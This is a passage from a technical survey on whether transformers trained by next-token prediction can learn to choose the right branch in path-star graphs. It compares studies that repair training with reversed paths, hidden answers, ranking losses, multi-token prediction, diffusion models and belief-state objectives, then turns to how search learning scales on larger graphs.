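The models fail on new graphs of the same kind they trained on, with the same number of arms, the same number of nodes and the same format. This is more surprising than a failure on longer arms would be, because neural networks often do badly on problems longer or larger than those in training. Except on the largest graph, the models do fit their training data, which means that they memorised the leading node for each training graph without learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

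The size of the training set doesn't seem to explain this either. Frydenlund repeated the experiment with two million graphs, ten times as many, and reshuffled the edges before every epoch. A six-layer transformer still failed in all 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. Ordinary training doesn't find a solution, even though a causal transformer can represent one. Frydenlund proved this by writing a solution in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

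### Reversing or hiding the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan then changed the training in two ways, each meant to remove one part of the supposed cause. The table shows the percentage of new graphs each model solved.

| Graph | Reversed: GPT-Mini | Reversed: GPT-2 large | Reversed: Mamba | Hidden: GPT-Mini | Hidden: GPT-2 large | Hidden: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
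| 2 arms of 10 nodes | – | – | – | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In *reversed-path training*, the model writes the path from the goal to the start. In the longer example, the answer becomes 4 8 2 5 7. The first node is a copy of the goal, and each later node is the parent of the one before it, so there is only one possible node at each step. All three models learned this on graphs with up to 10 arms, and GPT-2 large learned it with 20. Frydenlund's smaller model also succeeded in every run.

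Reversed-path training still uses teacher forcing, and the model still finds each node by looking up an edge from the node just revealed, but these lookups now solve the whole task. So teacher forcing isn't harmful by itself, but it causes trouble when the order of the answer leaves one token that the model can't determine by looking up an edge from the revealed nodes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take the success of reversed training as evidence that gradient descent can learn the backward solution. Reversed training shows this only for a model that writes each step down. A model that answers in the normal order has to complete all the backward steps within its layers before it writes the leading node, and it may not be able to learn that even if it can learn the steps one at a time.

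The second change tests that ability more directly. In *training with the answer hidden*, which the paper calls teacherless training, the model receives a row of identical dummy tokens in place of the correct earlier nodes. It still has to predict the real path, so the objective becomes the sum of

log P(rᵢ | p, $ … $)

over the answer positions i, where p is the prompt, rᵢ is the correct node and $ is the dummy token. At test time, the model also receives dummy tokens instead of its own output. Other researchers had introduced this method to speed up generation. Here it prevents the model from looking up an edge from a revealed node.

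It worked in only five of the 18 combinations of model and graph. GPT-2 large solved four of the graphs, and GPT-Mini solved only the smallest. In most of the other cases, the models couldn't fit the training data. Accuracy in those failures was zero instead of 1/d. This makes sense because a model that doesn't receive its earlier choices as input can't follow an arm by edge lookup.

Where the method worked, the model became accurate on the nodes nearest the goal first. GPT-2 large did this on graphs with five arms of five nodes, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues later reproduced the order. It fits the last column of the earlier table, where nodes farther from the goal are harder to predict from the prompt. Once the model has learned to find the goal's parent, it can use that node to find the one before it.

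A model that succeeds this way must work out the whole path and store it internally before it writes the leading node. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't look for the circuit that does this. The order of learning is consistent with backward chaining, but it doesn't show whether the finished model moves back one edge at a time or merges longer stretches of the path.

### What this says about the cause

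Hiding the answer during training gives the strongest evidence that lost supervision matters. When the model predicts the leading node, its input is almost the same as under teacher forcing. A dummy token replaces the start node after the prompt, but the prompt already contains the start node. GPT-2's causal mask also keeps this prediction from using any later dummy tokens. Yet hiding the answer raised GPT-2 large's full-path accuracy from 19.4% to 99.0% on graphs with five arms of five nodes. Since the model had no better information about the leading node and no more computation to choose it, the improvement must have come from what it learned by predicting the other nodes.

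Removing the shortcut did not help models learn the choice, which suggests that the shortcut was not interfering more directly, perhaps by pulling the weights into a poor solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large on only the leading node, so there were no later nodes from which to learn the shortcut. The model still scored close to chance, with 50.2% on two arms of five nodes, 18.9% on five arms and 10.4% on ten. Frydenlund got the same result with his smaller model.

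The shortcut reduces the full task to predicting the leading node alone, which the models can't learn under these conditions. So it doesn't seem to damage an otherwise learnable task. If the models could learn this prediction, the shortcut would do little harm. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues stored the graph in the weights, the leading node was learnable on its own, and ordinary next-token training on full paths also succeeded.

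This doesn't settle why the leading node is so hard to learn on its own. Frydenlund points out that the shortcut explains why the goal is the only remaining clue, but not why that clue is insufficient. The all-or-nothing argument is one possible answer. The model may also overfit the training graphs, or a shuffled edge list may make the arms hard to reconstruct. Experiments that change the objective but not the graphs or their format can't distinguish between these explanations.

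The 13 failed attempts with hidden answers show that blocking the shortcut isn't enough to make the task learnable. Three of the four graphs that models solved with hidden answers were solved only by GPT-2 large, which is bigger than the other two models and had already trained on text. The experiments don't separate the effects of size and earlier training.

Later work also suggests that ordinary next-token training can sometimes learn the choice. Frydenlund (2025) reports in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small changes to the task can make it learnable even when the shortcut remains available. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, solved many path-star graphs by training on up to 50 million examples with a loss that also covered the prompt.

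It is less clear how far the argument applies outside path finding. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write a resolution that follows from the backstory, but not to plan the backstory before it writes the opening conflict. They didn't test this, but they did test three-digit addition, where the first digits of the sum can depend on carries from the later ones. A small transformer needed fewer training steps with the answer hidden than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. This resembles the path-star results, but Bachmann and Nagarajan couldn't identify exactly what shortcut the model used.

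### The same lookup in a correct search

Although it is called a shortcut, edge lookup is the correct way to write every node after the leading node, and it works just as well at test time. It is also essential to a written search. The forward head in Ma and Sojoudi's construction uses it at every step to find the current node's children, and backward chaining uses it in the opposite direction.

The training tasks differ in whether choosing a branch requires more than an edge lookup. A model trained on search traces may try either branch first, so an edge lookup that can't tell them apart is good enough at a fork. The model also has to learn to track visited nodes and find the parent, but training on the trace teaches both. A model that outputs only the path has to choose correctly the first time, and the nodes after the fork are so easy to predict that training on them doesn't teach it how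 to choose.

This also qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that no program wrapped around such a model could recover a plan. On a path-star graph, a program could insert each leading node in turn, let the model follow the arm, and stop when an arm reaches the goal. That would take at most d attempts, because the model follows almost any arm correctly. The program would be doing the search, with the model only looking up edges.

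## Training changes that repair path-star learning, and what they say about the cause

Researchers have tried enough training changes to separate some of the possible causes of failure on path-star graphs. One possibility is that models predict the later nodes by edge lookup and so don't learn to search from them. In that case, changes that make those nodes useful for learning to search should repair the training. Other changes should help more if the cause is overfitting, the causal mask or the format of the graph.

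In the longer example from the last section, the arms are 7 5 2 8 4 and 7 3 9 1 6, and the goal is 4. The leading node, 5, is three lookups back from the goal.

### Overfitting and the causal mask

The original experiment drew node names from a pool of 100 and reused a fixed set of training graphs. Frydenlund argued in 2024 that this invites overfitting. For a graph with d arms and n nodes, there are

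100! / (100 − n)! × d

ways to name the nodes and choose the goal, which is about 10¹⁸ for two arms of five nodes. A training set will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals. The model can therefore link each answer to some accidental combination of nodes and ignore the goal.

He tested this by adding a copy of each training graph with a different goal. On graphs with three to five arms, the training and validation losses stopped diverging, so the copies prevented overfitting. But the *decoder*, a transformer with a causal mask that writes one token at a time, still chose the arm at random.

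Changing the type of model had a larger effect. In an *encoder-only* model, every position can read every other. Frydenlund trained one by hiding randomly chosen answer nodes and having the model fill them in. It solved graphs with two arms of five nodes in 4 of 11 runs. A larger version, trained with the extra goals, succeeded in all 11 runs for each of two, three and five arms, and in 10 of 11 for four.

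This comparison changes both the mask and the model's access to the shortcut. An *encoder-decoder* model helps separate the two changes. It reads the prompt without a mask but writes the path by ordinary next-token prediction, so it can use the shortcut just as a decoder can. With two extra goals per training graph, it still solved graphs with three arms in 5 of 11 runs, but it never solved graphs with four or five.

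The mask can't be the whole explanation either, because a model with separate unmasked encoders for the prompt and the answer did worse than the encoder-only model after the same training. Frydenlund suggests that the encoder-only model may write the goal into the goal's position in the answer and use it from there while processing the graph, but he didn't test this.

### Repairs that leave the shortcut in place

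In 2025, Frydenlund returned to the decoder and removed the known sources of overfitting. The model had eight layers, two heads per layer and vectors of width 64. It trained on 100 million examples generated during training. Each graph used only as many names as it had nodes, and the prompt gave the start and goal before the edges. He used five random seeds for each setting and counted a run as successful if the model wrote more than 95% of paths correctly.

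Ordinary training still failed in all 40 runs, on path-star graphs with two to five arms of five or seven nodes each, so overfitting to a fixed training set can't be the main cause.

Six changes made the task learnable on small graphs. The table shows the number of successful runs by arm length. Totals of 20 runs cover graphs with two to five arms, totals of 10 cover two and three arms, and the total of 5 covers two arms.

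| Change | Shortcut still available? | 5 nodes | 7 nodes | 9 nodes | 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Each arm's edges in forward order | yes | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hiding or replacing answer nodes | partly | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ranking future nodes | yes | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Training on split trees | partly | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
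| Random target on the arm | yes | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | – | – |
| Mixed arm lengths, up to the length shown | yes | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The model's success on the smallest graph may come from remembering problems it has already seen. Ignoring edge order, nine node names allow only 9! = 362,880 different problems, so the model sees each one about 275 times. With three arms there are about three billion problems, so the model can't rely on having seen the same one before.

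Putting the edges in forward order changes only the prompt. The arms are still mixed together, but within each arm the edges run from the start outward, as in "7 3, 7 5, 5 2, 3 9, 2 8, 9 1, 8 4, 1 6". With fully shuffled edges, a causal model needs two rules for connecting 5→2 with 2→8, depending on which edge comes first. In forward order it needs only one. The model can copy the name of the leading node from edge to edge along the arm until it reaches the edge that ends at the goal. It can still predict every later node by edge lookup, and Frydenlund's training curves suggest that it continues to do so after learning to choose the arm. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from reconstructing the arms through a causal mask.

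Hiding answer nodes makes the model do the shorter searches that edge lookup normally makes unnecessary. If the 5 and the 2 are hidden when the model has to predict the 8, it can't look up an edge from the 2 and must take one step back from the goal. If only the 5 is hidden when it predicts the 2, it must take two steps back. In some runs, Frydenlund replaced nodes with random ones instead, so that the model couldn't rely on the previous node. The differences between these versions were small. Hiding nodes and using forward edge order seem to address separate difficulties, since combining them solved graphs with five arms of nine nodes in 3 of 5 runs, while the same kind of hiding alone never did.

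The ranking method adds a second loss. After the start node 7, for example, the model should score 5 above 2, 2 above 8, 8 above 4, and all four above any node on the other arm. For each pair in which node a should rank above node b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 − (score(a) − score(b))).

This was the most successful change by a wide margin, and with it the model solved graphs with two arms of 15 nodes in 3 of 5 runs. On arms of 12 nodes, the leading node is ten steps back from the goal, but the model in this experiment had only nine layers, so it can't have been following one edge per layer back from the goal. It was probably merging stretches of path. Simpler losses that trained the model to predict the remaining nodes in no particular order, or that gave nearer nodes more weight, also worked on small graphs but were less reliable on larger ones. Frydenlund acknowledges that all these losses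 go beyond next-token prediction.

A *split tree* replaces each arm with a small tree, and the model writes out every node in the tree that contains the goal. At each fork, it must write the branch that doesn't lead to the goal before the one that does. If 5 has the children 2 and 8, and 8 leads to the goal, 4, then the answer is 7 5 2 8 4, although no edge runs from 2 to 8. Looking up edges therefore gives two candidates for the node after 5 and none for the node after 2. Choosing between the branches at 5 is also a smaller version of the choice at the start node. Frydenlund trained mostly on split trees, with 10% path-star graphs mixed in, and tested only on path-star graphs. Trees with more branches per fork worked much less well. He suspects this is because their training targets spread probability evenly over several children, as a failing model already does at the start node.

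With a random target, the prompt names any node on the correct arm instead of always naming the goal, but the answer is still the whole arm. If the target is 5, the model can copy it to get the leading node. If the target is 2, 8 or 4, the model needs one, two or three lookups. The nodes after the leading node are as easy to predict by edge lookup as before, so this change doesn't weaken the shortcut.

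Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) had tried much the same change without success in *The Belief State Transformer*. Frydenlund traced the disagreement to the original set-up, which had a fixed training set and 100 possible names, and put the goal after the edge list. The change worked in only 3 of 20 runs there, compared with 16 of 20 in his own set-up. A researcher who tried only a few seeds in the original set-up could easily have concluded that the change never works.

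Mixing arm lengths also provides short searches, since some of the training graphs have shorter arms. Varying the number of arms while keeping their length fixed failed in all 15 runs. Variety alone is evidently not enough, since a graph with fewer arms still requires a search of the same length.

Frydenlund concludes from these results that training lacks smaller subtasks, and that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary. The random targets and mixed lengths strongly support the second conclusion. His further claim that smaller subtasks are necessary is less secure, because putting edges in forward order worked in 18 of 20 runs on five-node arms without adding any shorter searches to the training targets. He also says he can't yet explain why subtasks should be necessary.

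### Scratchpads with no smaller steps

Frydenlund's most informative failures involve a *scratchpad*, text that the model writes before its answer. In one experiment, the model first had to list each arm's leading node and final node, sorted by leading node. For the example, the list would be "3 6, 5 4". The model could then find the goal, 4, in the list and copy the 5 next to it.

He tried four versions of this scratchpad, which differed in the order within each pair and in how the pairs were sorted. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, and all 4 were on graphs with two arms. With four arms, the model learned to list the leading nodes in the right order but couldn't match them with their final nodes. Its accuracy was 1/4 on the first match, 1/3 on the second and 1/2 on the third. The last match was always right because only one node remained.

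The model had no arm to choose here and, after writing 3, only had to follow a path without forks to its end. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part of the path-star task is reconstructing an arm, not planning. His conclusion is persuasive for these small graphs, because the model failed to reconstruct an arm even when no decision depended on it. The failure also fits his account of subtasks, because the scratchpad gives the model several long searches to learn from but no short ones.

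Scratchpads that listed all the nodes on the correct arm worked better. With five-node arms, the model succeeded in every run, whether it had to sort the nodes or could write them in any order. In the sorted list "2 4 5 7 8", no edge leads from 2 to 4, so a single edge lookup can't produce the 4. When the model could choose the order, it didn't discover that it could write the arm backward from the goal, one lookup at a time, even though models learn this method easily when the training answers use that order.

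Extra computation without extra targets doesn't seem to help. Frydenlund reports that Yin and colleagues gave a model blank tokens to process before its answer, and that it still failed. But they used the original set-up, where other problems may have hidden a benefit.

### Predicting two tokens at once

Multi-token prediction also leaves the correct earlier nodes visible. Huang and colleagues trained models with 16 million parameters on path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained to predict two tokens at a time reached 100% accuracy with half a million training graphs, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% however much data they used. All the models wrote one token at a time during testing, so the improvement came from training alone.

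In the longer example, the model must also predict the 2 at the start node, before it has seen the 5. Finding the 2 takes two steps back from the goal, one fewer than finding the 5. After seeing the 5, the model must also predict the 8. Two-token training therefore trains the model on some of the shorter searches that Frydenlund considers essential.

Huang and colleagues argue that multi-token training does more than prevent the shortcut. As a control, they used five-node binary trees, in which every node on the way to the goal has two children, so looking up a single edge isn't enough to determine the next move. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

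Besides removing the shortcut, the control makes the task easier in two ways. A binary tree with five nodes has two forks, and the choice at the fork nearer the goal is an easier version of the choice at the root. The tree is also at most two edges deep, so even the harder choice needs little search. Training on the leading node alone removes the shortcut without adding an easier choice, and models trained that way stayed at chance. The improvement therefore more likely came from the easier fork or the shorter search than from removing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also warn that, with enough data, a large model could memorise every possible tree of this size.

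They prove how two-token training can find the right circuit in a simplified two-layer model. It is the backward-chaining circuit described earlier for two arms of three nodes, with prompts such as

5 2 7 3 3 9 7 5 2 7.

The goal is always the ninth token and the start is the tenth. After the model reads the start, its main output must predict 5, and its extra output must predict the goal, which is 2. The extra output reads directly from layer 1, so its error signal reaches layer 1 without passing through layer 2.

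Training then proceeds in two phases:

1. The extra output has to produce the goal, which is always one position before the last token. Layer 1 therefore learns to attend to the previous token. The proof assumes that attention in this layer depends only on the distance between two tokens, so the same rule applies throughout the edge list, and the 2 in "5 2" collects the 5 before it.
2. With layer 1 now fixed, layer 2 learns to match the goal with the 2 in the edge list and output the 5 stored there.

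With next-token training, the error signal can reach layer 1 only through layer 2, which at first averages over all positions. The correct answer, 5, could be almost anywhere in the edge list but is never just before the goal, which is the last token. In the proof, the expected push on attention to the previous token is proportional to 1/648 − 1/100, which is negative. For tokens further back, it is proportional to 1/648 + 1/400. The first updates therefore move layer 1 away from attending to the previous token, which is the pattern required.

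This is the most precise account of how an extra target can help, but it covers very little of the full problem. The result for next-token training describes only the initial direction of learning, so it doesn't show that the model can never recover. A full transformer can apparently learn three-node arms with ordinary training, since Bachmann and Nagarajan list them as an exception. The circuit in the proof also only chooses the arm. Once the model has written 5, the circuit would output 5 again instead of 2, and the gradient that should correct this is exponentially small.

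In their larger test, on graphs with five arms of five nodes, the next-token model reached 97% accuracy on its million training graphs but did no better than chance on new ones. It was overfitting, which Frydenlund's set-up was designed to prevent. His failed runs with newly generated graphs show that overfitting alone can't explain the difference, but it may have made the difference larger.

The advantage also varied across other tasks. On logic puzzles where the model must find values that satisfy a formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On arithmetic puzzles where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

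### Filling in the answer from the goal

A *discrete diffusion model* starts with a blank answer and fills it in over several steps, in any order. Trainin and colleagues compared such models with next-token models built on the same 12-layer transformer, using ten seeds per graph size. Both could learn the task, but the data needed for next-token training grew much faster with graph size.

The diffusion models usually filled in the goal first and worked back to the start. This turns a long search into a series of single lookups. On graphs with forks at both ends, they started in the middle, where the next node was certain, and worked outward.

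Trainin and colleagues then varied the task to test whether this order explained the advantage. When the required answer was the reversed path, next-token models needed about as little data as diffusion models. When the answer was only the leading node, diffusion models needed about as much data as next-token models. The amounts also matched when the prompt revealed the first two nodes of the path. These comparisons are strong evidence that the advantage comes from being able to write the answer backward. The researchers conclude that the diffusion models never learned to look ahead.

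A model that can fill in nodes in any order won't necessarily find the backward order. Frydenlund trained encoder-only models in a similar way, but they did equally well when they wrote the whole arm in one step, and he found no sign that they used the backward order. Their success also varied greatly between random seeds.

Learning the shortcut early doesn't always prevent a model from learning the search later. In this comparison, the next-token models' training accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. The first jump came at the same time as the diffusion models' only jump, when both had presumably learned to follow single edges. The second came when the next-token models learned to choose the arm.

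Trainin and colleagues found that these next-token models learned much faster when the loss included the prompt. They suggest that predicting the edge list forces the model to represent the graph's structure, but they leave the exact mechanism open. The result is puzzling because the edges come in random order and are largely unpredictable.

### Training the model to store its future

Hu and colleagues changed what the model must store before it writes anything. Their *Belief State Transformer* has a forward encoder that reads the beginning of a text and a backward encoder that reads the end. It uses the two resulting vectors to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end.

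Suppose the forward encoder has processed the prompt and the 7, and the backward encoder has processed "8 4". The model must predict the 5 that follows the 7 and the 2 that comes before the 8. The forward encoder isn't given the position where the ending begins, so its vector must contain enough information to find the missing node wherever that is. Training uses all pairs of beginnings and endings, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. At test time, the model receives no ending and writes forward as usual.

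The name comes from the idea of a *belief state*, a summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the past itself. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* defines it as a vector b for which

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | past]

for every bounded function f of the tokens still to come. In the example, a belief state at the start node must determine the whole continuation, 5 2 8 4. Hu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained Belief State Transformer always has this property. From the forward vector alone, it could generate the last token, then the one before it, and so on. They also prove that perfect next-token or multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee this.

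The model solved all three graphs tested, which had two arms of five nodes, five arms of five nodes, and two arms of 20 nodes. Next-token training stayed at chance, and hiding the whole answer worked only on the smallest graph. Removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction reduced accuracy to chance. Small networks trained to read the forward vector could recover every future node on the smallest graph. During training, nodes near the goal became readable first, as we would expect if the model learns short searches before long ones.

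Previous-token prediction trains the model on single steps back from a revealed node, much like training on reversed paths. This fits Frydenlund's account, although Hu and colleagues attribute their success to the information in the forward vector. The two explanations are compatible, because learning those steps for every possible ending also forces that information into the vector.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* aims for the same property more simply, by training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. Frydenlund describes another method, by Yin and colleagues, in which a separate network compresses the upcoming answer into vectors that the language model must predict. A simpler baseline that predicted only which nodes were on the path did nearly as well. So for path-star graphs, training on targets from further along the path may matter more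 than how the model stores them.

### How parity fits into a path-star graph

Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why next-token training fails. They prove that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning to choose the arm is at least as hard as learning *parity*, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Parity is known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, and researchers conjecture that the data and computation required grow exponentially with the number of bits.

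The graph of "even" and "odd" nodes that Amiri and colleagues used for their lower bound shows how parity can fit into a path-star graph. In that graph, a path switches between even and odd nodes wherever the bit is 1. Adding a start node S that leads to the first pair, E₀ and O₀, turns it into a path-star graph with two arms. For the bits 1, 0, 1, the arms are:

- S → E₀ → O₁ → O₂ → E₃
- S → O₀ → E₁ → E₂ → O₃

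If the goal is E₃, the correct leading node is E₀ when the number of 1s is even and O₀ when it is odd. A learner missing any bit can only guess which arm is correct. A learner trained to predict the leading node therefore gets no credit for tracing only part of an arm, which is the all-or-nothing feedback that Bachmann and Nagarajan described.

In this construction, however, an arm of five nodes corresponds to only three bits. Difficulty that grows exponentially with the number of bits explains why long arms should be hard, but it does little to explain why training already fails on such short ones. Much of the difficulty must come from the random names and shuffled edges, which make an actual path-star graph harder to read than a list of bits.

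The theorem also does not cover the repairs, because they give the model something to learn from besides the final choice. For example, a random target close to the start turns a three-bit problem into one with fewer bits.

Frydenlund suspected that the task is hard because its answer depends heavily on one token, the goal. To reduce this dependence, he named several nodes from the correct arm in the prompt during training. This helped on small graphs, but naming a single random node worked better overall. He found little support for his suspicion, though he notes the extra nodes may have added too much noise for a fair test.

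### Is next-token training at fault?

Next-token training can learn this choice, so the strict claim that it can't is false. Small decoders trained by ordinary teacher forcing learned it with random targets, mixed arm lengths or a different edge order, even though they could still use the shortcut. Trainin and colleagues achieved the same result by including the prompt in the loss, without changing the graphs or the targets in the answer.

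There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn to look ahead. In Frydenlund's own experiments, ranking future nodes worked on much longer arms than any change that kept next-token prediction. Huang and colleagues found that two-token training did much better than next-token training on identical graphs, and the Belief State Transformer handled arms of 20 nodes.

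Frydenlund argues that the task, as originally posed, gives the model too few useful training examples. This explains why training on the leading node alone fails, and why the scratchpad of arm ends fails even when there is no choice to make. It also explains why adding shorter arms helps but changing the number of arms doesn't. It isn't obvious how a flaw in next-token prediction would explain these results.

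Differences in how many useful predictions each training graph provides may explain part of the disagreement. With a random target, a graph still contains only one prediction that requires more than edge lookup. Hiding several nodes creates more of these predictions, and ranking the future nodes creates some at almost every step. Frydenlund suggests that this is why training with random targets and mixed lengths uses data less efficiently. If he is right, next-token training might catch up when it gets the same number of short searches. Nobody seems to have tested this with the same graphs, model and amount of computation.

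Neither view explains why forward edge order or a loss on the prompt helps so much, why one seed succeeds where another fails, or why each of Frydenlund's repairs stops working as the arms get longer or more numerous. Frydenlund expects graphs with more varied shapes to provide better subtasks, but notes that Saparov and colleagues ran into similar limits on such graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan expect the failure to extend beyond path finding to harder planning problems, such as writing a story. Frydenlund expects it to be weaker there, because small changes make even the path-star task learnable. His experiments cover only synthetic graphs, so they don't test that prediction.

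## Experiments on larger graphs, with and without a written search

Each repair to path-star training stops working once the arms become long or numerous enough. To see whether learned search meets the same limit on other graphs, we need to separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Can a model learn to search if its training graphs are larger?
2. Can a trained model search graphs larger than any it trained on?
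3. At a fixed graph size, can it handle a longer lookahead or a new shape?

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The best-known scaling experiments, by Saparov and colleagues, address the first and third questions. Their test graphs are no larger than their training graphs, so we need other evidence to answer the second.

### Graphs that require a search

Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating training graphs. In the *naïve distribution*, they placed the nodes in a row and gave each one up to four parents from the nodes before it. The number of parents was one with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. They then shuffled the node names and picked a random start and a goal reachable from it.

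These graphs rarely need much lookahead. A node's parents can be anywhere earlier in the row, so paths skip over many nodes and stay short. A long lookahead also requires two long routes out of the start that share no later node, one to the goal and one elsewhere. With 41 nodes, lookaheads above 6 were extremely unlikely.

Making random graphs larger doesn't necessarily help. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, use a known formula for the average path length when each pair of N nodes has an edge with probability p:

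(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2.

With an edge probability of p = 0.3, the average shortest path is about 1.8 edges long in a graph of 26 nodes and 1.6 in a graph of 1,000 nodes. Lookahead can't exceed path length, so a benchmark can contain very large graphs and still require almost no search.

The *star distribution* consists of path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms. The *balanced distribution* is meant to require search but lack the regularities of a star. Each graph begins as a chain of L edges from start to goal, plus one or more rival chains of L or L+1 edges. At this stage, only the start has no parent and every other node has exactly one, which a model could exploit. Saparov and colleagues therefore add a chain leading into the start, then extra nodes with several parents or children. They choose L uniformly, so long lookaheads are as common as short ones. With 41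 nodes, L can be at most 20, because the graph must fit the start and two branches of 20 nodes each.

### New shapes and longer lookahead at the same size

They trained a six-layer model on each distribution, using 883 million newly generated examples with up to 41 nodes. The model trained on naïve graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some, such as 5, that sometimes occurred in its training data. The model trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naïve ones. Only the model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

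The right training graphs can therefore produce a search that works on graphs of other shapes. Longer lookaheads are a stricter test. The model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12 got no further than 14, although this limit comes from a single model and might differ with another seed. The direction of search already seems to vary between models. The model trained on lookaheads of up to 20 merged backward from the goal in its first four layers, while the one trained on lookaheads of up to 12 appeared to mix both directions.

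*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* includes a much clearer failure on new shapes. Two-layer models learned to determine which pairs of nodes were connected in random 20-node graphs, with almost perfect accuracy. On graphs with two separate ten-node chains, or two separate groups of ten fully connected nodes, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Adding layers and tuning the training settings didn't help. A graph counts as correct only if the model gets all 400 pairs right, so a model could score near zero and still get many pairs right. But the same models met this standard on random graphs, which suggests they had learned something specific to those graphs.

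### Training on larger graphs

To answer the first question, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs with different maximum sizes, using 14 random seeds for each size. They counted a model as successful if its training accuracy was at least 99.5% after 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of successful seeds shrank towards zero, and the test loss of the best seed rose at an increasing rate.

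These models trained on a fixed budget. The six-layer model that mastered 41-node graphs had seen nearly four times as many examples, but in batches of 1,024 instead of 256, so both experiments made roughly 900,000 weight updates. A seed that failed with small batches might have succeeded with larger ones or with more training. This experiment shows that search becomes harder to learn on larger graphs, but it doesn't identify a size at which learning becomes impossible.

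Next, they fixed the maximum at 31 nodes and varied the width of the model. Larger models reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of about 1, but a model's size had no clear relationship to how much more training it then needed to solve the task. Success depends so much on the seed that this comparison, with four seeds per size, could easily miss a moderate benefit from larger models.

The unusual design of these models doesn't seem to cause their trouble with larger graphs. Decoders with a causal mask, learned embeddings and rotary position codes, all common in current language models, had the same trouble and did not clearly benefit from extra parameters.

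All the runs also used the same optimiser, Sophia, and models that were tiny by current standards. The models had one attention head per layer and a reported hidden size of 16, although the one-hot codes for names and positions must make the full vectors longer. The scaling runs made the models wider without testing whether more layers would help on the largest graphs. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search. They also suggest training on gradually harder graphs, or using *looped transformers*, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

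### One step of a written search

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out the search makes it easier to learn on larger graphs. They used depth-first search, with a shorter trace than those described so far, which lists nodes in the order the search first reaches them and leaves out the returns. In the running example, with edges 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, the trace would be 7 3 9 5 2 instead of 7 3 9 3 7 5 2, so the model must write 5 immediately after the dead end at 9.

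It can do this without retracing its route. Depth-first search always continues from the most recently visited node that still has an unvisited child. A model without a causal mask could therefore find the next node in three operations:

1. Each edge in the list collects the names of both its nodes.
2. Each edge checks the trace to find out when the search visited its first node and whether it has visited its second.
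3. Among edges from a visited node to an unvisited one, the final position selects the edge whose first node is the most recent, and copies its second node.

After 7 3 9, only 7→5 qualifies, so the answer is 5. The number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the graph or the distance to the goal, so a constant number of layers can be enough. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers can be enough for traces that include the returns. It isn't known whether the trained models use either method.

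Three-layer models learned the task at every graph size that Saparov and colleagues tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that the total was far higher. A larger model would therefore help a developer who is short of data but has enough computing power.

Since three layers were enough throughout, depth can't explain the growing difficulty. Larger graphs contain more edges that the model could match by mistake and more visited nodes to rule out, so training probably has to make each lookup more precise.

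These experiments test single-step prediction. The researchers cut a correct trace at a random node and had the model predict the next node, so it never had to continue from its own mistakes.

Traces from naïve graphs rarely require the search to return to a node it visited long before, and a seven-layer model trained on them handled such returns poorly. When Saparov and colleagues inserted blank tokens at random places between the visited nodes, the model learned to return over longer distances, presumably because the blanks trained it to find nodes across larger gaps in the text. But performance still worsened on larger graphs in their scaling runs, which already included long and short returns equally often.

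They also tested selection-inference, which first picks a visited node with an unvisited child and then names the child. Four-layer models again struggled as the graphs grew, and larger models did no better on graphs of up to 45 nodes. On large graphs, the models were good at picking a node but poor at naming its unvisited child. Naming the child takes more than a simple edge lookup, because the model must also exclude children it has already visited. Phua and colleagues found that collecting this information from a trace was a weak point in their models too.

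### Scratchpads that forget earlier steps

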